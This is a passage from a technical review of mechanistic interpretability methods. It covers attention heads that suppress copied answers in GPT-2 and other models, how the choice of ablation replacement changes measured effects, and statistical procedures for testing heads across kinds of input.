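This could happen even if the heads behave the same way with every opening. The intervention might lower the logit of "Google" by the same amount each time, but change the top answer in fewer prompts with "Review" because "Google" starts with a larger lead over "Apple". The results fit this explanation fairly well, because openings with fewer true answers before the intervention generally had fewer afterwards. Comparing logit differences would test it directly.

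Campregher and colleagues tried nine other openings, including "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 favoured the same answer with every opening, though the strength varied slightly.

### Prompts that contain the true answer

Dotsinski and colleagues used a classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts by subject. More than half fell into two categories, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics". Almost all of these prompts require the model to name the company that makes a product, and most of the product names begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A prompt about the Honda Aviator contains "Honda" twice before the model has to name the maker, so the model can take the true answer from the prompt without recalling who makes the product.

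After the intervention, the model mostly gave the true answer in those two categories and in "Internet and Telecom", but it still mostly gave the false answer in every other category. The rise to 50% was therefore an average over a few categories where the intervention worked well and many where it worked poorly.

Campregher and colleagues found that the true answer appeared inside the subject in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With α = 10, which gave the most true answers in their rerun, GPT-2 answered correctly on 71% of these prompts and on 23% of the rest. Very little of this gap can have existed before the intervention, because GPT-2 gave the true answer on only 412 of the 10,000 prompts without it. About five-sixths of all the true answers at α = 10 came from prompts that already contained them.

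On the prompts without the answer, GPT-2 gave neither answer 45% of the time. Campregher and colleagues took this as evidence that the heads are not especially important for recalling facts. That is reasonable, but they used the original prompts, many of which tested facts that GPT-2 did not know. Some of the failures may therefore reflect missing knowledge, which no change to these heads could supply. The same doubt applies to the comparison of subjects, because Dotsinski and colleagues also went back to the original 10,000 prompts for it.

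The leak matters less in Pythia-6.9B, where only 28.6% of prompts contained the answer. On prompts without the answer, the intervention still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%, though this is much smaller than the 46-point change that first drew attention to the GPT-2 heads.

Prompts with and without the answer also differ in subject and in the kind of fact they ask for. A closer comparison would use the same products with and without the company's name, such as "Honda Aviator" and "Aviator". It would include only products whose maker the model can name from both versions.

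Dotsinski and colleagues also tried facts from MQuAKE, whose prompts mostly concern entertainment, sport, law and government. Of the 8,346 prompts they started with, GPT-2 small answered only about 500 correctly, and further filtering left 228. The intervention had little effect in most categories, and in "People and Society" it made false answers more common. The largest relative gain was in "Computers and Electronics", where true answers rose from two to eight out of nine. These results agree with the other evidence on subjects, but Dotsinski and colleagues call them tentative because the samples are too small to establish where the intervention fails.

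### Replacing the false statement with a true one

The prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by" keeps the repetition but uses a true statement. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 on this prompt should make "Apple" less likely if the heads suppress copying, but should change little if they suppress only statements that contradict what the model learned in training.

Campregher and colleagues found that the models gave the true answer steadily less often as α increased. GPT-2 small gave it on fewer than 90% of prompts at α = 5 and fewer than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppress a copied answer even when it is correct. This agrees with earlier work by Callum McDougall and colleagues, which described L10H7 as a head that suppresses copying in general.

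Distorting any head's attention might also damage predictions. Campregher and colleagues checked this by changing the attention of randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2. On prompts with a false statement, the model mostly still gave the false answer for α up to 10, so general damage is an unlikely explanation in GPT-2. They report no such control for Pythia or for prompts with a true statement.

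The smaller effect on true statements does not show that the heads are partly selective for falsehood. When the prompt contains "Apple", the model's memory also supports "Apple", so the model can still give that answer when copying supports it much less. To test for selectivity, a researcher would have to compare how much the two heads lower the copied token's logit after true and false statements. Campregher and colleagues counted answers, so their result rules out the possibility that the heads act only on false statements, but not that they act more strongly on them.

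### Heads that change sides

L10H7 and L11H10 kept favouring the true answer, though by varying amounts, when Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by type of answer. Some heads in Pythia-6.9B were less consistent. For example, L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average contribution over all prompts was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on the average would have missed it. These measurements cover only each head's direct contribution to the logits, and the researchers did not intervene on the heads separately for each type of answer.

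In another model, Gemma-2b, a head's effect could reverse when only the form of the false statement changed. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, set the output of individual heads to zero on questions about capital cities. When the prompt repeated a sentence, as in the experiments by Ortu and colleagues, removing any of four heads raised the probability of the false answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When a coherent passage supported the false answer instead, removing two of the four lowered that probability by 0.17 and 0.13. No one has reported this test for L10H7 and L11H10.

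### A different model on similar prompts

Dotsinski and colleagues also extended the study to Llama 3.1 8B, using 13,120 prompts in the original "Redefine" format. One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Disabling L27H20 had only a mild effect, and so did multiplying by 5 the relevant attention of L28H15 and L31H14, the two heads that most favoured the true answer. The share of true answers rose from 15% to 22%.

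This result comes from changing the model, whereas the tests with other openings, questions and subjects changed the input to GPT-2 small. The result limits the claim that a few heads control the choice, but it does not show that the GPT-2 heads fail on other text. The researchers also had to choose new heads in Llama by converting each head's output into logits, and they note that this method may be unreliable in larger models. The method may therefore have missed the heads that affect the choice in Llama.

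Larger models may also have less copying to suppress. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models and found that including a sentence in the prompt raised that sentence's probability less in larger models. An intervention against copying could therefore change fewer answers in a larger model, even if the model's heads were equally specialised.

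### What remains of the claim

It is still true that in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 attend to an answer given earlier in the prompt and make the model less likely to repeat it. They had this effect with the corrected data, every opening tested, all nine combinations of sentence structures and the question format. The evidence that the model normally relies on these heads is narrower, because the tests that removed them used only prompts that repeated the words just before the answer.

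The claim that strengthening these heads improves factual recall is much too broad. It is based on the top answer to a set of prompts that often already contained the true answer. When the prompt lacked the true answer or asked a question, weakening the false answer often made some other word the top answer instead of the true one. The heads also weakened true statements, so a developer could use the intervention to make GPT-2 more truthful only if they already knew the prompt was wrong.

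## Choosing what replaces the head's output

Unless researchers replace a head's output with zero, they usually take the replacement from the head's output on other text, so they have to choose a second set of inputs. Two researchers can test the same head on the same prompts and measure different effects if one replaces the head's output with its average over Wikipedia and the other uses its average over the test prompts.

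*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts. Let z(x) be the output at one position on input x, and let μ be its average over a reference set of texts. Then

$$z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where δ(x) is the part specific to this input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts. Replacing it with the mean removes only δ(x), so anything the head does in the same way throughout the reference set remains.

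### Four replacements

The common replacements answer different questions:

- Zero ablation shows whether the model can do without everything the head writes. Besides the claimed function, it removes any constant contribution that later layers rely on. It can also cause damage simply because those layers rarely or never received a zero from this head during training.
- Mean ablation shows whether the model needs the head to respond differently to different inputs. It removes every departure from the average, including departures that have nothing to do with the trigger.
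- Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another text, drawn at random. It shows whether the model needs the output to match the current input. It removes all the information specific to that input and inserts information about the other text, such as the name of someone the prompt never mentions.
- Patching from a matched counterfactual prompt uses the head's output on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. It shows whether the model needs the head's response to that difference. It also removes the response to anything else that differs between the prompts.

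*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect a head's neutral state to be zero. The other replacements can also mislead later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this spoofing and distinguishes it from the harm done by deleting information. To reduce spoofing, it replaces the output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss L:

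$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,L(x;\, h \leftarrow a)\,\big]$$

Replacing the head's output with the constant that minimizes the loss raises the loss no more than zero, mean or resampling ablation does. It does not eliminate spoofing, because any constant may carry some information to later layers. A constant fitted to one set of prompts can also supply something that later layers need on all of them, so a small effect does not show that the head does nothing on those prompts.

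Balogh found that replacing the outputs of four repetition heads with their averages worsened predictions on sentences without a repeated word, while replacing them with zeros did not. Spoofing might explain this result. If the averages came from text with repetition, they would have signalled a repeat where there was none.

### The text behind a mean

The choice of reference text can matter a lot. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference at every position, and another 3 at positions where its trigger occurs. The claimed function is the extra 3. A researcher tests the head at the last position of template prompts, where the trigger always occurs, so the head contributes 4. If contributions add up, the measured effect is 4 minus the replacement's contribution.

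| Replacement | Share of averaged positions with the trigger | Contribution of the replacement | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | None averaged | 0 | 4 |
| Mean over natural text | 10% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Mean over passages shown twice | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean over the templates, last position only | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| Mean over the templates, all 15 positions | 1 in 15 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Output on a matched prompt without the trigger | 0% | 1 | 3 |

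The head behaves identically in every row. Replacing its output with the mean over the last position of the templates shows none of its response to the trigger, because every prompt has the trigger there and the mean preserves that response. Averaging over all 15 positions of the same prompts gives an effect of 2.8, so researchers need to report which positions they averaged over as well as which texts. Zero ablation overstates the effect of the claimed function because it also removes the head's constant contribution. The matched prompt gives exactly 3 only because the invented pair of prompts differs in nothing but the trigger.

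Resampling from natural text would also give an average effect of 2.7 here, because nine draws in ten would lack the trigger and give an effect of 3, and the tenth would give 0. In real models, later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs, so the effect of an average vector can differ from the average effect of the outputs that went into it.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared mean ablation with resampling on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, taking both replacements from sentences with three unrelated names. Resampling gave lower faithfulness, although the difference was statistically significant only when the test replaced whole components rather than individual connections. Faithfulness under mean ablation also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average, even though they all came from the same generator. This makes sense because an average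 over one sentence is the same as a resampled output, and adding more sentences dilutes the names in each.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

An informal experiment posted on an online forum found that zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean gave very different results in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The experiment measured a feature (a direction in the model's activations) that became active at the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The test sequences contained a random opening, a pair of tokens, a short gap and the first token of the pair again. Zeroing head L12H3 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean increased it by 7%.

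The experimenter had half drafted an account in which the head drives this feature, but abandoned it after seeing the second result. The explanation offered was that the model never receives a zero from the head in training and reacts unpredictably to one. That is plausible, but the mean was taken over the same test sequences, which all contain a repetition, so it may have preserved part of the signal the experiment was meant to remove. A mean over similar sequences without repetition would help distinguish the explanations. If it also left the feature unchanged, the 57% would probably reflect a constant contribution or the unfamiliar zero. If the feature's activity fell, the original mean had hidden the head's response to repetition.

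The two methods don't always disagree. In the same experiment, ablating L12H6 reduced another feature's activity by about 30% with either replacement.

*Thinking Sparks!* had a related problem when comparing groups of five heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The practical versions of mean ablation often separated the groups only weakly, and the study's main tests used zero ablation. A larger separation doesn't by itself make zero ablation more trustworthy, because the groups might differ mainly in their constant contributions. The paper therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model does worse when the heads are removed completely, not as an estimate of what they normally compute.

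### Replacing one number with another

A well-chosen counterfactual can separate two functions that a cruder replacement would mix together. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that use the number in prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-". The model often continues with a somewhat larger number, so changing the first number should change which continuations are most likely.

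Path patching replaces activations only along chosen routes through a model. In this experiment, the researchers patched every route through one head at a time, replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt that differed only in its number. For comparison, they also used the head's output from a run with random noise added to the input.

They measured the probability that the model would continue with any number at all, which was 88.1% without an intervention. They also used KL divergence to measure how far the probabilities of the different numbers shifted relative to one another.

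| Heads replaced | Probability of a number, noisy input | Probability of a number, different number | Shift among numbers, noisy input | Shift among numbers, different number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H6 | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| L6H1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% | 0.883 | 3.393 |

Noise can destroy information about both which number the prompt contains and whether it contains a number at all. Substituting another number changes only which number it contains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that L5H6 and L6H1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. This would explain why noise made a numerical continuation less likely while another number had almost no effect on its probability.

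The separation is clearest when all heads are replaced together. With outputs from a different number, the model was as likely as before to continue with some number, but its preferences among numbers changed far more than with noise. Replacing L5H6 alone shifted those preferences slightly, so this head may also carry a little information about the number's value.

A researcher who wants to know how the model uses the number's value should therefore take the replacement output from a prompt with a different number in that position. One who wants to know how the model recognises numbers should use a prompt with another kind of word there. Noise is less suitable for either purpose because it can produce activations unlike any the model normally encounters. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caution that nobody can be certain which method gives the more accurate picture without already knowing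 the mechanism.

### A mean over control prompts

Swapping outputs between prompts causes a problem when the head copies names. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied a phase early in training when Pythia models get IOI prompts wrong more often than right. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name to the repeated one on 31.7% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin suspected that a group of heads that copied the repeated name caused these errors.

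Suppose the prompt repeats "John", and a researcher replaces these heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt that repeats "Alice". If the model's answer improves, the heads may have stopped promoting "John" or started promoting "Alice" as a competitor. The swap removes one name and inserts another, so the researcher cannot tell which change improved the answer.

Dahiya and Blondin avoided this with what they call a control mean:

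1. They chose the heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on another and then fixed the selection. For Pythia-160M, this gave 21 of the 144 heads.
2. They divided the remaining names and templates into two groups with nothing in common.
3. From the first group, they built prompts in which no name was repeated, using 64 pairs of names in both orders. They averaged each head's output at the last token, which gave one fixed vector per head.
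4. From the second group, they built ordinary IOI prompts using 192 pairs of names. They replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at the last token with the fixed vectors and measured the logit difference.

The average covers many names in both orders, so it does not insert any particular competing name. Like the average that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, it comes from prompts without a repeated name, so it does not preserve the heads' usual response to repetition. Using names and templates that do not appear in the test prompts keeps information specific to those prompts out of the replacement.

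The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.804 in Pythia-160M, 0.285 in Pythia-410M and 0.381 in Pythia-1B. In a separately trained 160M model, the increase was 0.180, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.362. Dahiya and Blondin also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name. The measure for this stricter test rose in all four models, but its interval excluded zero only in the official 160M and 410M models. The results therefore support the claim that the heads favoured the repeated name over the correct one more strongly than the claim that removing their influence helped the correct name against other names too. The intervals are based on only three or four groups of templates.

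The control mean still includes anything the heads do equally in prompts with and without repetition, such as promoting names in general, so the measured effect excludes it. This is appropriate for a claim about the repeated name, but not for a claim that the model could do without these heads altogether.

To test whether the heads carried the name itself, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with vectors from a prompt that had a different name there. In the official 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257. This is evidence that the heads copy names, although the new name was a confound in testing whether the heads did harm.

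Random vectors can also test whether an effect depends on the inserted content. In layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the name with activations from a matched prompt, which raised the logit difference by 0.953. Random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the increase came from disrupting the original state rather than from the name in the matched prompt.

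The same study used a different mean for L8H9, a head that suppresses the repeated name later in training. It averaged over all the prompts and token positions for each sentence template. Replacing the head's output with this mean lowered the fully trained 160M model's logit difference by 2.66. Dahiya and Blondin explicitly separate the two procedures, because a reader could not tell from "mean ablation" alone which one they had used.

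### A finding that survived a change of replacement

Some results depend much less on the replacement. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia-1.4B's head L12H0, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". On passages from the Pile, they calculated how much of the head's total reduction in loss came from this behaviour and how much from others, such as forming acronyms.

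The head's direct effect is its contribution to the logits without any further processing by later layers. For this effect, promoting the next item accounted for 38.2% of the reduction with mean ablation and 33% with resampling. For the total effect, which includes the response of later layers, the shares were 27% and 30%. In all four cases, promoting the next item had the largest share of the behaviours identified.

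Measuring only the indirect effect through later layers changed the ranking. Promoting items further along the sequence then accounted for 12% with mean ablation and 11% with resampling, compared with 6.5% and 5.8% for promoting the next item. The choice of which effect to measure therefore mattered more than the choice between a mean and a resampled output.

This agreement is reassuring, but the comparison was narrow. The mean came from the batch of Pile passages under test, and the resampled outputs came from randomly chosen text of the same general kind. Gould and colleagues did not compare these replacements with zero or with a mean over prompts that all require the next item in a sequence. Such a mean could have preserved part of the behaviour they were trying to remove.

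### Choosing and reporting the replacement

The claim should determine the replacement. If the claim is that a head responds to a repeated name, the reference texts should resemble the test prompts but contain no repeated name. If the claim is that the model relies on the head's varying output in everyday text, a mean over natural text is more suitable. A researcher can then work through these steps:

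1. Write down what the replacement should preserve and what it should remove.
2. Choose reference texts to match, and count how often the trigger occurs at the positions that go into the replacement.
3. Use separate texts to select the heads, build the replacement and measure the effect.
4. Apply the same kind of replacement to matched control heads. Also test the original heads on inputs without the trigger, where a large effect would point to a second function or to damage from the replacement itself.
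5. Repeat the test with a replacement from different text, or with zero, and report both results even if they disagree.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) describe their replacements in enough detail for a reader to interpret the effects. They compared ordinary models with models that duplicate or reuse layers. To measure how well the models learned tasks from worked examples, they averaged each head's output at the last token over 29 tasks, then replaced the head's output at the last position with this mean while the model answered questions from 19 other tasks. To measure loss on 10,000 web documents, they replaced the output at every position with a mean over natural text. They also specify that the replacement is made before the output matrix, which rules out the slicing error that Huang found.

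The two means suit different questions. The mean over 29 tasks preserves what prompts with worked examples have in common and removes information about the particular task. The mean over natural text preserves the head's typical output on ordinary writing. A head could therefore matter in one test but not the other partly because the replacements differ, so the two effect sizes are not directly comparable.

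Kapl and colleagues took their general method from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which repeats its tests with zeros and with the output of a different head chosen at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with a mean over corrupted inputs from the task.

Repeating an experiment with a different replacement can support one part of a claim while weakening another. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data, first replaced heads' outputs with their means on the source language. When it used zeros instead, removing the selected heads still reduced accuracy, which supported the claim that they matter. But the results varied more when it kept only a chosen set of heads and zeroed the rest. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters,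 keeping only one comparison set preserved much of the accuracy, even though removing that set reduced accuracy much less than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads can perform the same function, or that zeroing the remaining heads can help by removing interference.

The description of a replacement can be short. For a head that supposedly responds to repeated names, it might read: "We replaced the head's output at the last token with its mean last-token output over 500 prompts that used other names and templates and never repeated a name." A reader can then tell that the measured effect includes the head's response to repetition but excludes anything the head does in every prompt of this kind.

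## Running the same test across several kinds of input

A researcher who measures a head's effect on one kind of input learns only about inputs that the same rule can generate. To find out whether a head that matters on repeated random tokens also matters in prose, the researcher has to ablate that head on both. Searching for a new head on each kind of input would not answer this question, because every ranking has a top head.

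### The procedure

A test across families has seven steps:

1. Choose the families before looking at any results, and write down where the head should have an effect and where it should not.
2. Divide each family into a selection set and a test set with no names, templates or source documents in common.
3. Rank the heads on the selection set of one family. Then freeze the list of heads, the rule for making the replacement activation and the measure.
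4. Ablate the frozen heads on the test set of that family and on the test set of every other family.
5. In every family, ablate them again on matched inputs without the trigger.
6. In every family, ablate control heads matched by number and layer.
7. Report all the results in one table, including the families where the heads did nothing.

Testing heads on separate inputs from those used to select them protects against mistaking noise for an effect. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05 nats, the top-ranked head would still seem to have an effect of about 0.13 nats. A second measurement of that head on new inputs would be zero on average.

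In step 3, the researcher uses the same rule for computing the replacement in every family, such as "the head's mean output over inputs from this family without a repetition", but recomputes the replacement for each family. This avoids inserting an average over random tokens into the model's processing of an English sentence. A positive result therefore shows that the same head matters in both families, but not that it has the same output in both.

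The starting family limits what the test can find. For example, selecting heads on random tokens may miss one that works only in prose. If time allows, the researcher can repeat the procedure starting from each family. The results form a square table with a row for each selection family and a column for each test family. Each diagonal entry shows how much the heads matter in the family used to select them, and the other entries in its column can be compared with it.

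### A worked example

Two hypothetical heads, A and B, both ranked highly on repeated random tokens. The researcher tests them on new random blocks, on templates that repeat a name, and on natural repeated spans (corpus passages that repeat a phrase of several words). Each input x<sup>+</sup> with a repetition has a match x<sup>−</sup> without one.

Let ℓ(x) be the intact model's loss on the target token, in nats. The model's gain from repetition is

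$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x^-) - \ell(x^+)\big]$$

If ℓ<sub>h</sub> and G<sub>h</sub> are the loss and the gain after ablating head h, the effect of the head is the fall in the gain:

$$e(h) = G - G_h = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_h(x^+) - \ell(x^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_h(x^-) - \ell(x^-)\big]$$

A head's effect is the damage from ablating it on inputs with the trigger minus the damage on matched inputs without the trigger. If ablating head A raises the loss by 0.50 nats on natural spans with a repetition and by 0.05 nats on matched spans without one, its effect is 0.45 nats. The subtraction removes damage unrelated to repetition, as long as that damage is equally large in both versions.

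The table gives each effect in nats and as a percentage of the gain. The upper control limit is the 95th percentile of effects among control heads from the same and neighbouring layers.

| | Repeated random tokens | Templates | Natural repeated spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model's gain | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Head A | 1.20 (13.3%) | 0.90 (22.5%) | 0.45 (30.0%) |
| Head B | 0.80 (8.9%) | 0.06 (1.5%) | 0.04 (2.7%) |
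| Upper control limit | 0.10 (1.1%) | 0.08 (2.0%) | 0.05 (3.3%) |

Head A exceeds the control limit in all three families. Its raw effect falls by more than 60% between random tokens and natural spans, but its share of the gain from repetition rises from 13% to 30%, because the gain falls even faster. So A matters less in natural text if its effect is measured in nats, but more if it is measured as a share of the gain.

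Head B's effect exceeds the control limit only on random tokens. On the other two input families, its effect is no larger than that of many arbitrary heads, so the evidence supports a claim only about random tokens. Averaging over the three families would hide this, because B's mean effect is 0.30 nats, almost four times the mean control limit of 0.077. A researcher who tested only on random tokens would have described A and B as similar heads that differ somewhat in strength.

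### When dividing by the gain misleads

Percentages of this kind cannot be added across heads. In Wang's test of GPT-2 small on repeated random blocks, the shares for the five highest-scoring heads and for the rest of their group sum to 134%, but removing the whole group eliminates only 94.7% of the gain. Head A's 13% on random tokens therefore does not mean that the rest of the model supplies the other 87%.

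Dividing by the gain also magnifies measurement error when the gain is small. Suppose the intact model gained only 0.15 nats from natural repetition, and head A's effect was 0.045 nats with a margin of error of 0.05. The estimated share would still be 30%, but the true share could lie between about −3% and 63%. In that case, the researcher should report the effect in nats and omit the percentage.

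Wu and colleagues found extreme cases of this when they scored circuits on single prompts. Their score compares how much the circuit's output and the full model's output change when a clean prompt replaces a corrupted one, and it is zero when the two changes are equal. For one agreement template in GPT-2 small, most prompts scored close to zero, but one scored about 20. High scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed, so the calculation divided by a number near zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others.

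A few such prompts can dominate an average of percentages, so it is safer to average the effects and the gains separately over a family and divide once at the end, as in the table above.

### Choosing the controls

The researcher needs controls for every kind of input because the effect of removing an arbitrary head varies with the input. Removing any head from an early layer, for example, might hurt the model's predictions more on a long passage than on a short list. If the researcher measured the controls only on random tokens, this general effect would look like evidence that the role of the head under study transfers to prose.

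Huang's October 2026 study of GPT-2 small is a useful example of how to draw control sets. Three of its five selected heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, then 1,000 sets with the same distribution over layers. Each layer-matched set had to contain three different heads from layer 0 and exclude all the selected heads. Otherwise, one strong head could count three times in a single set, or a selected head could become part of its own control.

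If k of B control sets do at least as well as the selected set, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of Huang's 1,000 sets of either kind matched the selected heads on new copying prompts, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. Wang compared each group of heads with only five control sets, which is too few, since the smallest possible p under the same formula would be 1/6, or 0.17. The comparison is still convincing in GPT-2 small, where the layer-matched sets account for a median of only 1.9% of the gain, far less than the group does.

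A single head in GPT-2 small can be compared with only 11 others in its layer, so even the head with the largest effect cannot reach a p-value below 1/12, or about 0.08. Adding heads from neighbouring layers allows lower p-values, but those heads are less closely matched. Some of Wang's groups in larger models contain more than half of a layer's heads, which leaves too few for a matched control group, so Wang also reports controls matched by size alone.

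### Separating sampling noise from a family difference

In the worked example, head A's effect is 0.90 nats on templates and 0.45 on natural spans. Whether a new sample of inputs would show the same gap depends on how much the effect varies from one input to the next. If s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations in the two families, and n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of inputs, the standard error of the gap is

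$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.45 nats on templates and 0.90 on natural spans, where the inputs are more varied. With 100 inputs from each family, the gap has a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.65 nats. With 10 inputs from each, the interval is about −0.17 to 1.07, which includes zero, so the two families might not differ.

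The researcher should also calculate intervals for the percentages. With 100 inputs per family, the rise in A's share from 22.5% on templates to 30% on natural spans has an interval from about −4 to 19 percentage points, even if the gains are known exactly. Because that interval includes zero, the rise in share would not be well established, even though the fall in nats between the same two families would be. In practice the gains are uncertain too, so the researcher should resample the inputs many times and recalculate both the effect and the gain each time.

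Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in real circuits. They calculated the exact effect of patching each connection between components in GPT-2 small for individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used a common gradient-based approximation instead. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 inputs give a standard error of 5% of the mean effect, which is adequate for most comparisons between families. These figures are for connections on template prompts, and a head's effect in prose may vary more.

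Méloux and colleagues also tested how much the choice of inputs changes the list of components that a search selects. They used three methods across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B:

| Change to the inputs | Mean overlap between circuits (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|
| Resampling the original prompts with replacement, 100 times | 0.561 |
| Generating new datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 |
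| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 |

Resampling the original prompts, with no change of wording, altered the circuits more than paraphrasing did, so the last row alone does not show that paraphrasing replaced part of the circuit. A difference between families is convincing only if it is larger than the difference between two samples from the same family.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to changes in the prompts than particular connections are to sampling noise. The table supports this only weakly, because a new dataset has its own sampling noise and should not produce more stable circuits than resampling does. The three conditions probably also differed in other ways. For example, the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement. They recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if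 the mean overlap is above 0.8, a threshold that their own resampled circuits do not meet on average.

Wu and colleagues found two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small that pass this comparison. Ordinary variation between prompts would have lowered the overlap within each group as well as the overlap between the two groups.

Resampling works only if the resampled units are independent. A hundred prompts from one template represent that template well, but they include only one of the many templates someone could have written. Positions within a document are also related, so researchers should resample whole documents rather than individual positions.

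Repeated runs of one prompt don't show how results vary across sampled prompts. In the symbolic experiments by Li and colleagues, the counts of the two symbols determine the prompt in three of the four orderings. Five runs with different random seeds therefore had identical inputs and, as expected, selected the same heads. For this reason, they give no prompt-sampling intervals for those orderings.

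Another mistake is to compare only whether a head's effect exceeds the control limit in each family, and not the size of the effect. If the effect is just above the limit in one family and just below it in another, the two effects may be almost equal. The researcher has to test the difference between the families directly. For Head B, such a test would easily detect a difference, since its effects are 0.80 and 0.06 nats.

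### Copying and addition in GPT-2 small

Huang's study compared two families, copying prompts and additions. It combines several of the precautions above, and most of them changed the conclusion.

The first precaution was to check the intervention itself. Adding more families might not have exposed the faulty program, because it always alters the same mixture of heads, so its effects could have repeated on new prompts and even in new families. None of its top five heads were in the corrected version's top five. Huang found the error by auditing the code, and the corrected program includes automatic tests to check that it zeroes one head's values and leaves the others unchanged.

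Accuracy could have hidden damage in both families because it was at its floor on addition and near its ceiling on copying. On copying, the intact model's mean log-probability of −0.83 means it typically gave the correct word a probability of only 44%. A loss of 0.412 nats, the mean effect of the five selected heads on new prompts, would lower that to about 29%. The correct word could easily remain the top prediction, leaving accuracy unchanged.

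The ranking of all 144 heads was very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the copying data. Huang removed the heads one at a time, so the 0.412 nats is an average of five separate effects. Removing all five together could do more or less damage than the sum of those effects. The selected heads clearly mattered more for these prompts than arbitrary heads, including those from the same layers, which had a mean effect of 0.051 nats.

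The evidence that the heads mattered specifically for copying was much weaker. The difference between their effect on copying and their smaller effect on addition had a p-value of 0.078, which rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun with 500 prompts per task. Huang had committed in advance to doing the rerun and to reporting it whatever the outcome.

Adding prompts does not necessarily lower this kind of p-value. It makes the selected heads' margin more precise, but the control distribution stays wide if arbitrary heads differ in how much they affect the two tasks. The rerun suggests that the first margin was partly luck. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the selected heads had a margin of 0.492 nats, and none of the 1,000 random sets matched it. Task specificity therefore held in DistilGPT2 but not in the other model under the same procedure.

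### Why Huang's heads are not the usual induction heads

In Wang's test on repeated random tokens, the five heads with the highest induction scores were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. None of them is among Huang's top five. Other measurements support Wang's ranking. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) found in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that L5H1 had the highest score in the same model, and Wang and colleagues placed L5H5 and L6H9 among the top five.

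The tests on short word lists and long random blocks used different measures as well as different inputs, so their results don't establish that GPT-2 small copies the two kinds of input with different heads. The induction score measures attention, while Huang measured the effect of removing one head. That effect can be small for an induction head because other heads copy in its place. It tends to be larger for heads in the first two layers because every later layer receives their output.

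Zero ablation could add to this by removing a constant contribution that later layers need for any task. L1H3 is a plausible case, because the mean-field study found that it mostly attends to the start-of-text marker. L0H10 might contribute something more specific to the task, since Wang and colleagues identified it as a duplicate token head in sentences about giving. Neither explanation has been tested directly on Huang's prompts.

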